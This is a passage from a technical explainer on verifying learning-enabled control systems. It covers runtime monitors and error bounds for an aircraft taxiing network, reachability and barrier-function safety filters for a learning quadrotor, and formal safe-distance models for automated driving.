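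The preferred monitor tracks the aircraft's position by adding up GPS velocity readings. Another finds the centreline in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection. A third, used if the other two are unavailable, adds up accelerations measured by the inertial sensors. Small errors accumulate in the GPS and inertial sums. Over 30 seconds, a sideways velocity error of 0.05 metres per second becomes 1.5 metres, which is Boeing's whole allowance, and an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes 4.5 metres. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS position estimate whenever its own is better.

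A program called the monitor selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. The contingency manager uses that monitor's estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This can avoid an unnecessary stop, which would leave the aircraft obstructing the runway.

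The Collins team used software tools to generate the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both programs meet those specifications. Other tools checked the assume-guarantee contracts between the parts and assembled the assurance case. The proofs do not cover sensor accuracy, so a correct selector may choose the wrong monitor if the GPS error is larger than the monitor reports.

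To test the design, the team deliberately trained poor networks to taxi the aircraft. One was trained only on morning images and tested at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no figures for how often the monitors acted too late or stopped the aircraft needlessly, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

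Cofer also raises the general question of whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS and inertial sensors measure position without interpreting images, but no comparable sensor detects a person who has walked onto the runway. Darkness or hidden markings can also affect both the vision monitor and TaxiNet.

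*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a related scheme that chooses between continuing, slowing down and stopping based on how likely the aircraft is to run off the side of the runway. It estimates confidence by combining several sources, including a monitor for images that differ from the training data.

### Images unlike the training data

The Collins design also uses a monitor for unfamiliar images, known as an out-of-distribution detector, to decide when the aircraft may recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. A common method reduces each image to a few numbers, often taken from an inner layer of the network, and records their average and spread over the training images. The monitor then measures how far a new image's numbers are from the average, relative to the spread.

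Suppose the numbers are brightness and contrast, and brightness has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An image with average contrast and a brightness of 130 is three standard deviations from the average. Better measures also account for how the numbers vary together. If bright training images always had high contrast, a bright image with low contrast would be suspicious even if neither number was unusual alone. Another method trains a second network to compress the training images and rebuild them. The network rebuilds familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the image is unlike those in training.

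Engineers still have to choose a threshold. If they set it so that 1% of familiar images trigger an alarm, a camera that takes ten images a second will cause a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Practical monitors therefore usually wait for several suspicious images before acting, which delays the response to a real problem.

An unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong estimate. Fremont and colleagues at first drew a tyre mark on the simulated runway, then removed it because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. A monitor might have raised a false alarm over it. The network can also err on familiar images. After the first retraining, the aircraft still failed in 18% of runs, although the same Scenic program had generated both the training images and the starting conditions of those runs. A monitor that compared the opening images with the training data would probably not have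 flagged them.

### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction uses the size of the network's errors rather than how unusual its images are. Engineers run the network on n images with known true positions that they did not use for training, and record the size of each error. To get an error bound that holds with probability at least 1 − α, they take the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

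If the next image comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest old error is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds for any network and any error distribution, because the argument uses only the order of the errors.

Suppose the engineers have nine morning images and want a 90% bound. Then k is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the bound is the largest of the nine errors, which is 0.8 metres in the table below. If TaxiNet puts the aircraft 0.6 metres from the centreline, the engineers can conclude with 90% confidence that it is at most 1.4 metres away, just inside Boeing's limit.

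| Conditions | Errors in metres | Errors above 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 of 9 |
| Afternoon, with a shadow that adds 0.5 m to each | 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 4 of 9 |

In the afternoon, the bound fails on 44% of these images instead of the promised 10% or less. When the estimate is 0.6 metres, the true distance could now be 1.9 metres. This failure doesn't show up in the calculation, which uses only the morning errors. The engineers would need afternoon images with known positions, or a separate monitor that detects the change.

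The stated probability also applies to one image at a time. If the bound for each image has a 10% chance of failing, the engineers have no guarantee for a whole run of 30 images. To be 99% confident that all 30 bounds hold, they could limit each bound's chance of failure to 1 in 3,000, but they would then need at least 2,999 test images. They could instead record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs. The largest of those 99 values bounds every error in the next run with 99% probability, provided the next run resembles the others.

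### A learned stand-in for the camera

Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway requires a model of what the camera will show, which monitors and error bounds don't provide. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to be that model. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for everything else that varies between pictures from the same spot, and produces an image. They trained it on X-Plane images as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator competes with a second network trained to tell X-Plane images from generated ones.

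Connecting the generator to a small version of TaxiNet gives a single network that verification tools can handle, with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The group divided the starting states, up to 10 metres and 10 degrees to either side, into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated bounds on the steering angle over every image the generator could produce there. The group used these bounds to guarantee that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The combined network later became a competition benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues describe the task as checking whether the network's output stays within a margin of a simpler linear model.

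The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If its training images contained no runway crossing, the proof could hold while the real aircraft veered off at the first one. Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore measured recall, or how much of the range of plausible images the generator captures. High recall makes the guarantee more relevant, but it is measured on sample images, so it cannot rule out a missing case. The underlying problem is that nobody knows how to model mathematically which images are possible in the real world, as Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*.

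Research in 2025 and 2026 has extended this approach more than the others. Cai and colleagues tightened the proofs by joining several steps of the control loop into one large network, so the verifier loses less information between steps. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines a GAN with reachable sets and gives only a partly probabilistic guarantee to keep the computation feasible.

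Researchers also disagree about how much variation the generator should include. A GAN's extra numbers encourage variety, but a verifier needs a small set of realistic images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the underlying problem and uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that such a generator leaves out the changes in lighting and weather that make the problem hard. They keep a few extra numbers but give each a physical meaning, so that a range of numbers corresponds to a range of conditions. Their proof allows the conditions to change at every step, which is cautious because real weather would change less.

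Their generators are smaller and more accurate. On the taxiing task, one with 50,000 parameters matched unseen X-Plane images better than the original GAN, which has 2.76 million. They did not repeat the taxiing proof, since others had already completed it. Instead, they tried to prove that a simulated car with a camera stops before it reaches an obstacle, and divided the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

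| Images and generator | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a violation | Cells unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the violations have little to do with the network, because no controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states. That figure comes from applying the formula for the warehouse cart to the car in this benchmark, which slows by about 7.9 metres per second every second at full braking.

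The complete result for grey images took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, which is a lot of computation for a problem with two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original perception network with one that is easier to verify. In a separate comparison with a ten-hour limit, their method proved 120 cells for the replacement and 10 for a network of the original type and size, though the replacement's distance estimates were less than half as accurate. All the training and test images came from simulators, and the researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

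### What the aircraft needs from the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid modelling the camera by leaving both it and the network out of the proof. They analyse only the controller and the motion of the aircraft, and allow the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates could lead there. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees the aircraft's safety, so any network that violates it can put the aircraft in danger. This assumption serves as a specification for the network, written in terms of its estimates rather than pixels.

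A state is unsafe if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centre of the taxiway or has turned more than 35 degrees away from it. The simplest version of the model divides positions into left, centre and right, and headings into left, straight and right. The network can therefore output nine combinations, and the controller can steer the aircraft straight, left or right.

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight when a wrong estimate makes it turn right. It is now in the right-hand band, more than 2.7 metres from the centreline, and heading further right. If it holds this heading it will leave the taxiway, and if it turns right again it will exceed 35 degrees, so only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, so the assumption permits those three. One of them wrongly places the aircraft in the centre band, but this is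 harmless because the controller still turns left. Boeing has used such conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

The assumptions are small enough to serve as monitors. In the simplest version, the assumption has 7 states and the model of controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 position bands, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. In service, the aircraft does not know its true position, so the monitor uses only the sequence of estimates. This makes it stricter than an assumption that could also refer to the true position.

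Păsăreanu and colleagues measured a network's errors on 11,108 images and used them to build a probabilistic model of how often this monitor would stop the aircraft. With one set of error rates, the network reports that an aircraft in the left-hand band is in the centre 68% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities in that model gives about an 8% chance that a run will violate the assumption by the second estimate. Over longer runs, the probability of a violation approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor therefore needs a fallback that the aircraft can use often, such as the slow and halt commands in the Collins design.

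*Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, 2024) later presented the worst-case and probabilistic models as two versions of the same method. Both replace the network and its surroundings with something simpler but still depend on the model of how the aircraft moves.

In the taxiing example, that model is too coarse for the proof to carry over to a real aircraft. It treats every heading within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline as straight, and in the model an aircraft that goes straight never leaves its position band. A real aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off the line moves sideways by almost 0.9 metres every second. Starting from the centre, it would leave the taxiway after about nine seconds, and the monitor would raise no alarm if the network kept outputting "centre, straight". The versions with more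 position bands have the same problem because they keep the same three heading bands. Păsăreanu and colleagues believe the method can be extended to hybrid systems, which would model the aircraft's motion as continuous.

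## A quadrotor that learns while it flies

A proof about a neural network may no longer hold once the network learns something new. Verifying each new version would not help much, because a controller that has just begun to learn is usually bad and would fail the check.

In earlier demonstrations of learning robots, people relied on a pilot who could take over, an empty test track or a safety net. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) instead put a safety guarantee around the learning algorithm. The team tested this on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, which learned to follow a target height close to the floor.

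### A game against the disturbance

The framework needs an approximate model of how the machine moves. For vertical flight, the state is height and vertical speed. The acceleration depends on thrust, gravity and a disturbance d, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Nobody knows d exactly, so the engineers assume a range, such as up to 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction.

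The safe set comes from an imaginary game between the controller and an opponent. The controller chooses the thrust to keep the drone between the floor and the ceiling, while the opponent chooses the disturbance d from the assumed range to make the drone hit one of them. The score is the drone's smallest distance from the floor or ceiling during the flight, and it is negative if the drone crosses either. V(x) is the score when both sides play perfectly from state x, and the safe set contains all states where V(x) is at least zero. A controller that can avoid a crash against the worst d can also avoid one in real air, provided the real disturbance stays within the assumed range.

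Suppose full thrust can slow a fall by 5 metres per second every second, and the worst disturbance takes away 1.5 of that, leaving 3.5. A drone falling at 2 metres per second then needs 2²/(2 × 3.5), or about 0.57 metres, to stop. At a height of 1 metre, V is 0.43 metres. At 0.5 metres, V is −0.07 metres, so the drone is outside the safe set even though it is still in the air.

While V is positive, the learning algorithm may send any command. When V falls to zero, the safe controller takes over and chooses the thrust that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. In theory the switch is immediate, whereas SOTER's switching rule allows for a delay.

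### Why the cost grows exponentially

For most machines, no simple formula gives V. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation that V satisfies, computes it on a grid of states. Each grid point x starts with l(x), its present distance from the nearest limit. The program then repeats this update until the values stop changing:

V_new(x) = min { l(x), max over u of min over d of V_old(x′) }

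Here u is the command and x′ is the state a moment later. The calculation also gives the safe controller, which applies the u that achieves the maximum. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists the method's strengths, including its ability to handle nonlinear motion, bounded disturbances and safe sets of any shape.

The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 values for each variable, a grid covering height and vertical speed has 10,000 points. A full model of a quadrotor has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation, so its grid would have 10²⁴ points. A computer that handled a billion points per second would take about 30 million years to complete a single update.

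Some systems can be split into smaller ones. If ten variables fall into groups of four, four and two, three separate grids need about 200 million points in total, instead of 10²⁰ for a single grid. Bansal and colleagues describe similar results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. The split is exact for some systems and gives an approximate safe set for others, which engineers can keep conservative.

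A robot that learns must also repeat the calculation as its model changes. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) report in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that work on such updates had been limited to systems with about two variables. They combined decomposition with adaptive grids and started each calculation from an earlier solution, which made updates at least ten times faster. They demonstrated the method on a simulated ten-variable quadrotor in wind.

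### Learning how large the disturbance is

The range for d must be wide enough to contain the real disturbance, or the proof no longer guarantees safety, but a wider range shrinks the safe set and leaves the drone less room to learn. Fisac and colleagues let the drone estimate the range from its own flight data. The difference between its measured acceleration and the model's prediction is a measurement of d. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from noisy data, turns these measurements into an estimate of d and a standard deviation for every state. The 95% interval at each state becomes the new range for the game.

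The 95% applies to one state at a time, just as TaxiNet's error bounds applied to one image at a time. Existing methods could efficiently compute the chance that several intervals are all correct, but only for about 25 states, so in flight the group used a simpler check at the drone's current state.

This check calculates λ, the probability that d lies within the assumed range here, given the latest measurements. Suppose the estimate of d was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the assumed 95% range runs from −0.98 to 0.98. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 with the same standard deviation, λ drops from 95% to 64%. Once λ falls below a threshold the engineers chose, the safe controller takes over, even if the quadrotor is well inside the safe set.

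Retreating can help because the range does not have to be right everywhere. Suppose the drone is in a state where V is 0.4 metres, and the range is correct at every state where V is exactly 0.2. To get below 0.2, the drone would have to pass through one of those states, and there the safe controller can stop V from falling. The drone therefore stays safe even if the model is badly wrong close to the floor. The check on λ guarantees only that the safe controller will keep V from falling at the current state with a probability of at least λ. It doesn't establish that the range is correct at every state where V is 0.2, and the group calls the check's wider use a heuristic.

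### Learning from free fall, and a fan on the floor

In the first flight, the learning controller started in mid-air with all its weights set to zero, so the drone fell. At the edge of the safe set, the safe controller commanded full thrust, and the drone hovered just above the ground. Control passed back and forth between the two controllers for a while. After about 40 seconds the learning controller managed to climb, and after 60 it was roughly following a target height that alternated between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres. The interventions slowed the learning, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands and the safe controller kept overriding those commands.

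Another flight tested whether the drone could revise its safe set. It began with the cautious range of ±1.5, gathered data for 10 seconds and then spent about 2 seconds computing a new range and a new safe set. With so little data, the new range was too narrow and the new safe set too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the range, λ fell, and the safe controller repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and λ triggered no interventions after that. Although the drone left the first, overcautious set during the flight, it never left the final computed set.

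For the last experiment, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor, assumed a disturbance range of ±2, and did not let the drone recompute its safe set. After about 45 seconds they turned on a floor fan pointed slightly upwards, whose effect was strongest near the ground. With the check on λ, the drone detected the mismatch and kept out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without the check, it hit the ground several times even though the safe controller was working as designed, because the fan's disturbance exceeded the range assumed in the proof.

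The comparison isolates the effect of the check, but it consists of one flight with the check and one without. The laboratory setup also made the problem easier. Motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position, and a separate onboard controller kept it steady sideways, which left only two state variables for the safety analysis.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A safety filter can use the same idea of a safe set but change commands more gradually. Most such filters rely on a control barrier function, written h(x). It must be negative in every state that breaks the requirement. In every state where h is zero or more, at least one action that the machine can perform must also satisfy

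dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. As in the filter for the hypothetical formation flight, h may shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts with h at zero or above therefore stays there.

At each step, the filter takes the learner's command u_L and finds the permitted command u that is closest to it:

minimise (u − u_L)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors.

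For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on u, so the task is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a small computer can solve many times a second.

If a drone must stay at least 0.5 metres above the floor and its height is z, then h = z − 0.5. If the controller directly commands the vertical speed u, then dh/dt = u. With α set to 0.5 per second, the condition becomes u ≥ −0.5(z − 0.5). At a height of 2.5 metres, the drone may descend at up to 1 metre per second, so the filter leaves a command to descend at 0.8 metres per second unchanged. At 1 metre, the limit is 0.25 metres per second, and the filter reduces the same command to that speed. Even if the learner keeps commanding a faster descent, the drone slows as it approaches the minimum height and never goes below it.

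A real drone cannot change its speed instantly, so h has to account for the stopping distance. Suppose the drone can slow its fall by 3.5 metres per second every second, the floor is the only limit and there is no disturbance. For a falling speed v, h is then z − v²/7, which equals V in the game above. With α at 2, the greatest permitted downward acceleration is 3.5(2h/v − 1), and a negative value means the drone must brake. The table shows what happens when the drone is falling at 2 metres per second and the learner commands a downward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

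| Height | h | Greatest permitted downward acceleration | With the filter | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.43 m | 1.5 m/s² | accelerates at 1 | accelerates at 1 |
| 1 m | 0.43 m | −2 m/s² | brakes at 2 | accelerates at 1 |
| 0.57 m | 0 m | −3.5 m/s² | brakes at 3.5 | brakes at 3.5 |

The filter starts braking earlier than switching does, and brakes more gently. Switching lets the learner act freely for longer and then overrides it completely, so control can pass back and forth at the edge, as it did in the first quadrotor flight. A larger α makes the filter behave more like switching. With α at 10, the drone could still accelerate downwards at up to 4 metres per second squared from a height of 1 metre.

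Fisac and colleagues noted that correcting the learner's command just enough would in theory have kept their drone safe. They chose the strongest safe action instead because it builds up more margin in case the model is wrong. A filter that makes only the necessary correction leaves little margin if its model overestimates how well the robot can brake. Filters also require someone to write down h, which Miller and colleagues point out is difficult when nobody knows the unsafe states in advance.

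### A network proposes the proof

The formula for h follows from school physics for a falling drone, but it is much harder to find for a quadrotor that can also tilt and spin, so researchers train a neural network to represent h. They also train networks to represent Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a target state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If a controller halves a drone's distance from its route every second, the squared distance is a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its value every second.

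Such a function is called a certificate. It lets a verifier check an inequality state by state instead of simulating every possible path. Training alone does not guarantee that a network is a certificate, because it only penalises violations at the states in the training data. A verifier therefore searches the whole region for a state that breaks the inequality.

Suppose a network has learned h = z − 0.3v for the falling drone. At a height of 0.9 metres and a speed of 3 metres per second, this h is zero, so the state counts as safe. But the drone needs v²/7, or about 1.29 metres, to stop. The verifier returns this state as a counterexample, the engineers add it to the training data, and the network learns a curve closer to z − v²/7. The loop ends when the verifier proves the inequality for every state in the region, which is not guaranteed to happen. The same loop can train the controller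 together with its certificate.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with the verifier α,β-CROWN. The verifier treats the controller, the machine's motion and the certificate as one large function and calculates bounds on it, as was done for the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers can also include these bounds in training, which favours networks that are easy to verify. The target state complicates the check because the Lyapunov function stops shrinking there. In one example, Li and colleagues allow a tolerance of one millionth at that state, so the check does not strictly prove that the system settles exactly there.

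Barrier functions in continuous time are harder to check because dh/dt depends on the slope of the network as well as its output. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extended line bounds to these slopes. Their program divides the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and splits any piece for which the bounds are inconclusive.

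### Proofs for small models, samples for large ones

Vertovec and colleagues certified learned barrier functions over the entire region in all six of their benchmarks, which include a cart that balances a pole. The quickest proof took 1.7 seconds. The slowest took 36 minutes, and the program examined about 3 million pieces. They also ran dReal, a solver that works with the exact formulas, on four of the benchmarks. dReal took more than ten minutes on the benchmark that their method finished in 1.7 seconds, and it ran out of time on two others. The benchmarks were all mathematical models, and nothing was tested on hardware.

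dReal can still deal with small systems. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), it proved the Lyapunov conditions for a controller that keeps an iron ball floating in a magnetic field. The model has three state variables, and the evaluation was again numerical.

A harder benchmark in the verification competition involves the stability of a learned controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. A proof then applies to that network, and engineers would also need a bound on the approximation error to extend it to the quadrotor.

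The 2026 evidence for a quadrotor with all 12 state variables comes from samples. Earlier work verified each learned barrier for one fixed environment, so a new map meant training and verifying again. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) trained one barrier function that describes the drone's state relative to a single obstacle, so the same network can be used for every obstacle on a map. They prove that if a barrier satisfies the inequality in relative coordinates, it satisfies it for every obstacle, provided those coordinates contain enough information.

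A barrier function must include the direction of the obstacle, for instance, as well as the drone's distance and speed relative to it. A drone that approaches an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust, so gravity limits its braking, whereas a drone that approaches from above can brake with its rotors.

The theorem is proved, but the trained network has not been proved to satisfy the inequality it requires. Bhave and Khound checked the network at sampled states and describe the result as a statistical estimate. If engineers test a million random states and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million states violate the inequality. But a drone does not visit states at random, and a learner that keeps pushing toward the edge of the safe set could spend much of its time in the few states that do. The controller also uses extra safeguards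 that the theorem does not cover.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) reports more flight tests of learning under a barrier function, using a Crazyflie, a quadrotor that weighs 38 grams. A network learns the part of the drone's motion that the standard model misses, much as the Gaussian process did in 2017. In one version, the network learns during flight from up to the last 60 seconds of data, starting only after the drone has collected enough. Motion-capture cameras again supply the drone's position, which it would have to estimate itself outside a laboratory. The speed estimates are noisy, which makes the network's predictions noisy too.

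### Too cautious, or no way out

Worst-case analysis reduces performance. If the assumed disturbance in the falling-drone example exceeded 5 metres per second squared, full thrust could not overcome it, and the safe set would be empty. Fisac and colleagues warn that demanding a confidence close to 100% can have this effect. They instead narrow the range of assumed disturbances as data come in, and monitor λ in case the range has become too narrow. This gives the drone more room to manoeuvre, but replaces a worst-case guarantee with one that depends on a statistical model.

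Miller and colleagues have a different complaint, that filters change each command as little as possible without regard to any other goal, so a small correction now may lead to a long detour later. They credit a method called shielding with both safety and the best possible performance. Shielding works out in advance which actions are safe from each state, and the robot then learns using only those. Like Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, it involves solving a game and requires a model of the machine, and it can take a lot of computation.

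A more serious problem is that the filter may find no permitted action. Suppose the engineers of the falling drone had assumed that it could brake at 5 metres per second squared when it could manage only 3.5. At a height of 0.4 metres and a speed of 2 metres per second, their h would be zero and the filter would require braking at 5. The drone cannot brake that hard, so the quadratic program has no solution. Bhave and Khound note that a common recipe for building barrier functions by hand has this weakness because it does not guarantee that the machine is strong enough to satisfy the condition.

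Verification can rule this out for a single barrier function. The inequality that Vertovec and colleagues check includes the motors' limits, so proving it shows that a permitted action exists in every state where h is zero or more. The proof depends on an accurate model of the motors.

The problem returns when there are several obstacles. One wall may require the drone to accelerate right while another requires it to accelerate left. The drone can satisfy either condition alone but not both, like the F-16 caught between a ridge and another aircraft. Bhave and Khound assume that a common action exists and leave the question open. Engineers could instead train one barrier function for the whole map, but they would have to verify it again whenever an obstacle moved.

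Another option is to define the safe set by a fixed backup manoeuvre, as Guardrails does on the X-62A, so that in the model the drone always has at least one safe manoeuvre. This set is usually smaller than the largest possible safe set, because it leaves out states from which only some other manoeuvre would work.

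## Automated driving among people

The running example in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* is an automatic emergency braking system, which brakes a car when it detects an obstacle ahead. A neural network detects and classifies objects in camera images, and a controller sets the braking force based on the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The system's environment includes the car's driver as well as other vehicles and pedestrians.

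Errors in the network's output affect braking and steering. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) describes a simulated car that should change lanes when it comes within 15 metres of a broken-down vehicle. In one run found by the search tool VerifAI, the vehicle was 30 metres away, but the car's perception system estimated 14.5 metres, close enough to trigger the lane change.

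The braking system must keep the moving car a safe distance from everything around it. A similar requirement was easy to state for the warehouse cart because walls do not move. But suppose φ requires a gap of 20 metres and another driver cuts in 5 metres ahead. The car has now violated φ without doing anything wrong. If the environment model E allows other drivers to do this, no control program can satisfy φ, but if E forbids it, the proof does not cover ordinary traffic. A usable specification has to state how the car must behave toward other road users and what behaviour may be expected of them.

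### A safe following distance

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed such a specification in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway with vehicles on all sides. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires that the car never cause an accident. It turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

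- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind accelerates until it responds and then brakes only moderately. Write v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ for the response time, a for the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_min for the least braking it then applies, and b_max for the hardest braking of the front car. The safe distance is

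d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if b_min is smaller than b_max, as the proof assumes. After the cars reach the same speed, the front car stays slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

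RSS leaves the values of these parameters to regulators. The table uses illustrative values, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a equal to 2 metres per second squared.

| Response time | Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
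| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 65.4 m |

In the last row, the rear car treats the car in front as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. A lower b_max lets cars drive closer together, but makes it more likely that a real driver will brake harder than the model allows.

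The condition that b_min is smaller than b_max is easy to overlook. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s². With a response time of half a second, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains almost 1.9 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car if the gap started at 1 metre.

### Why a car that follows the rule never hits the one in front

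Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe again.

The safety proof is an induction over time, like the proof for SOTER's decision module. The gap is safe at the start, and a collision is impossible while it stays safe. At the first moment it becomes unsafe, the gap is exactly d, which is enough for the proper response to prevent a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In both cases the argument can start again from there.

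RSS applies this calculation to each nearby vehicle separately. Each calculation sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest. These limits never conflict because none of them requires the car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a conflict could arise if a car also had to accelerate when somebody approached fast from behind, because it could then have to accelerate and brake at once.

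For cars approaching each other in the same lane, RSS requires enough room for both to stop, and harder braking from the one on the wrong side. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the distance rules for both directions as theorems about the cars' motion and formally verifies them. It treats forward and reverse driving separately, assuming that a car stops fully before switching between them.

These proofs assume that the positions and speeds of other cars are known. For sensing, the 2017 paper proposes at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object. Its target is one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, but it requires only about 100,000 hours of recorded data because it multiplies the subsystems' error probabilities. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, and their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once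 in a billion hours. But fog or low sun can affect several sensors together. If 1% of one subsystem's errors coincided with errors in the other, joint failures would occur at about 300 times the target rate.

### Every lawful movement of other road users

Set-based verification predicts, while the car is driving, the space that other road users could occupy. The car is safe, with respect to the behaviours and uncertainties in the model, if the space it occupies never overlaps theirs. Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*.

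The space that another car could occupy grows quickly with time. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared and brake at 8, and obeys a limit of 14 metres per second. After one second it could be anywhere within a 6-metre stretch of road, and after three seconds anywhere within a stretch of almost 34 metres. If an automated car had to prove a ten-second plan safe against all such movements, every route would soon be blocked.

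Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, avoids this by verifying only the beginning of each plan together with an emergency manoeuvre. Christian Pek developed the method at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW, and published it with Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the same year. For each new plan, the software takes these steps:

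1. It computes the reachable set of every other road user, keeping only movements that traffic law allows.
2. It works out where the car could remain safe indefinitely, for example by standing still outside a junction.
3. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory that leaves the plan at the last safe moment, avoids all the reachable sets and ends in one of those places.
4. If it finds one, the car may follow the new plan up to the point where the two separate. If not, the car keeps to the fail-safe trajectory from the previous round.

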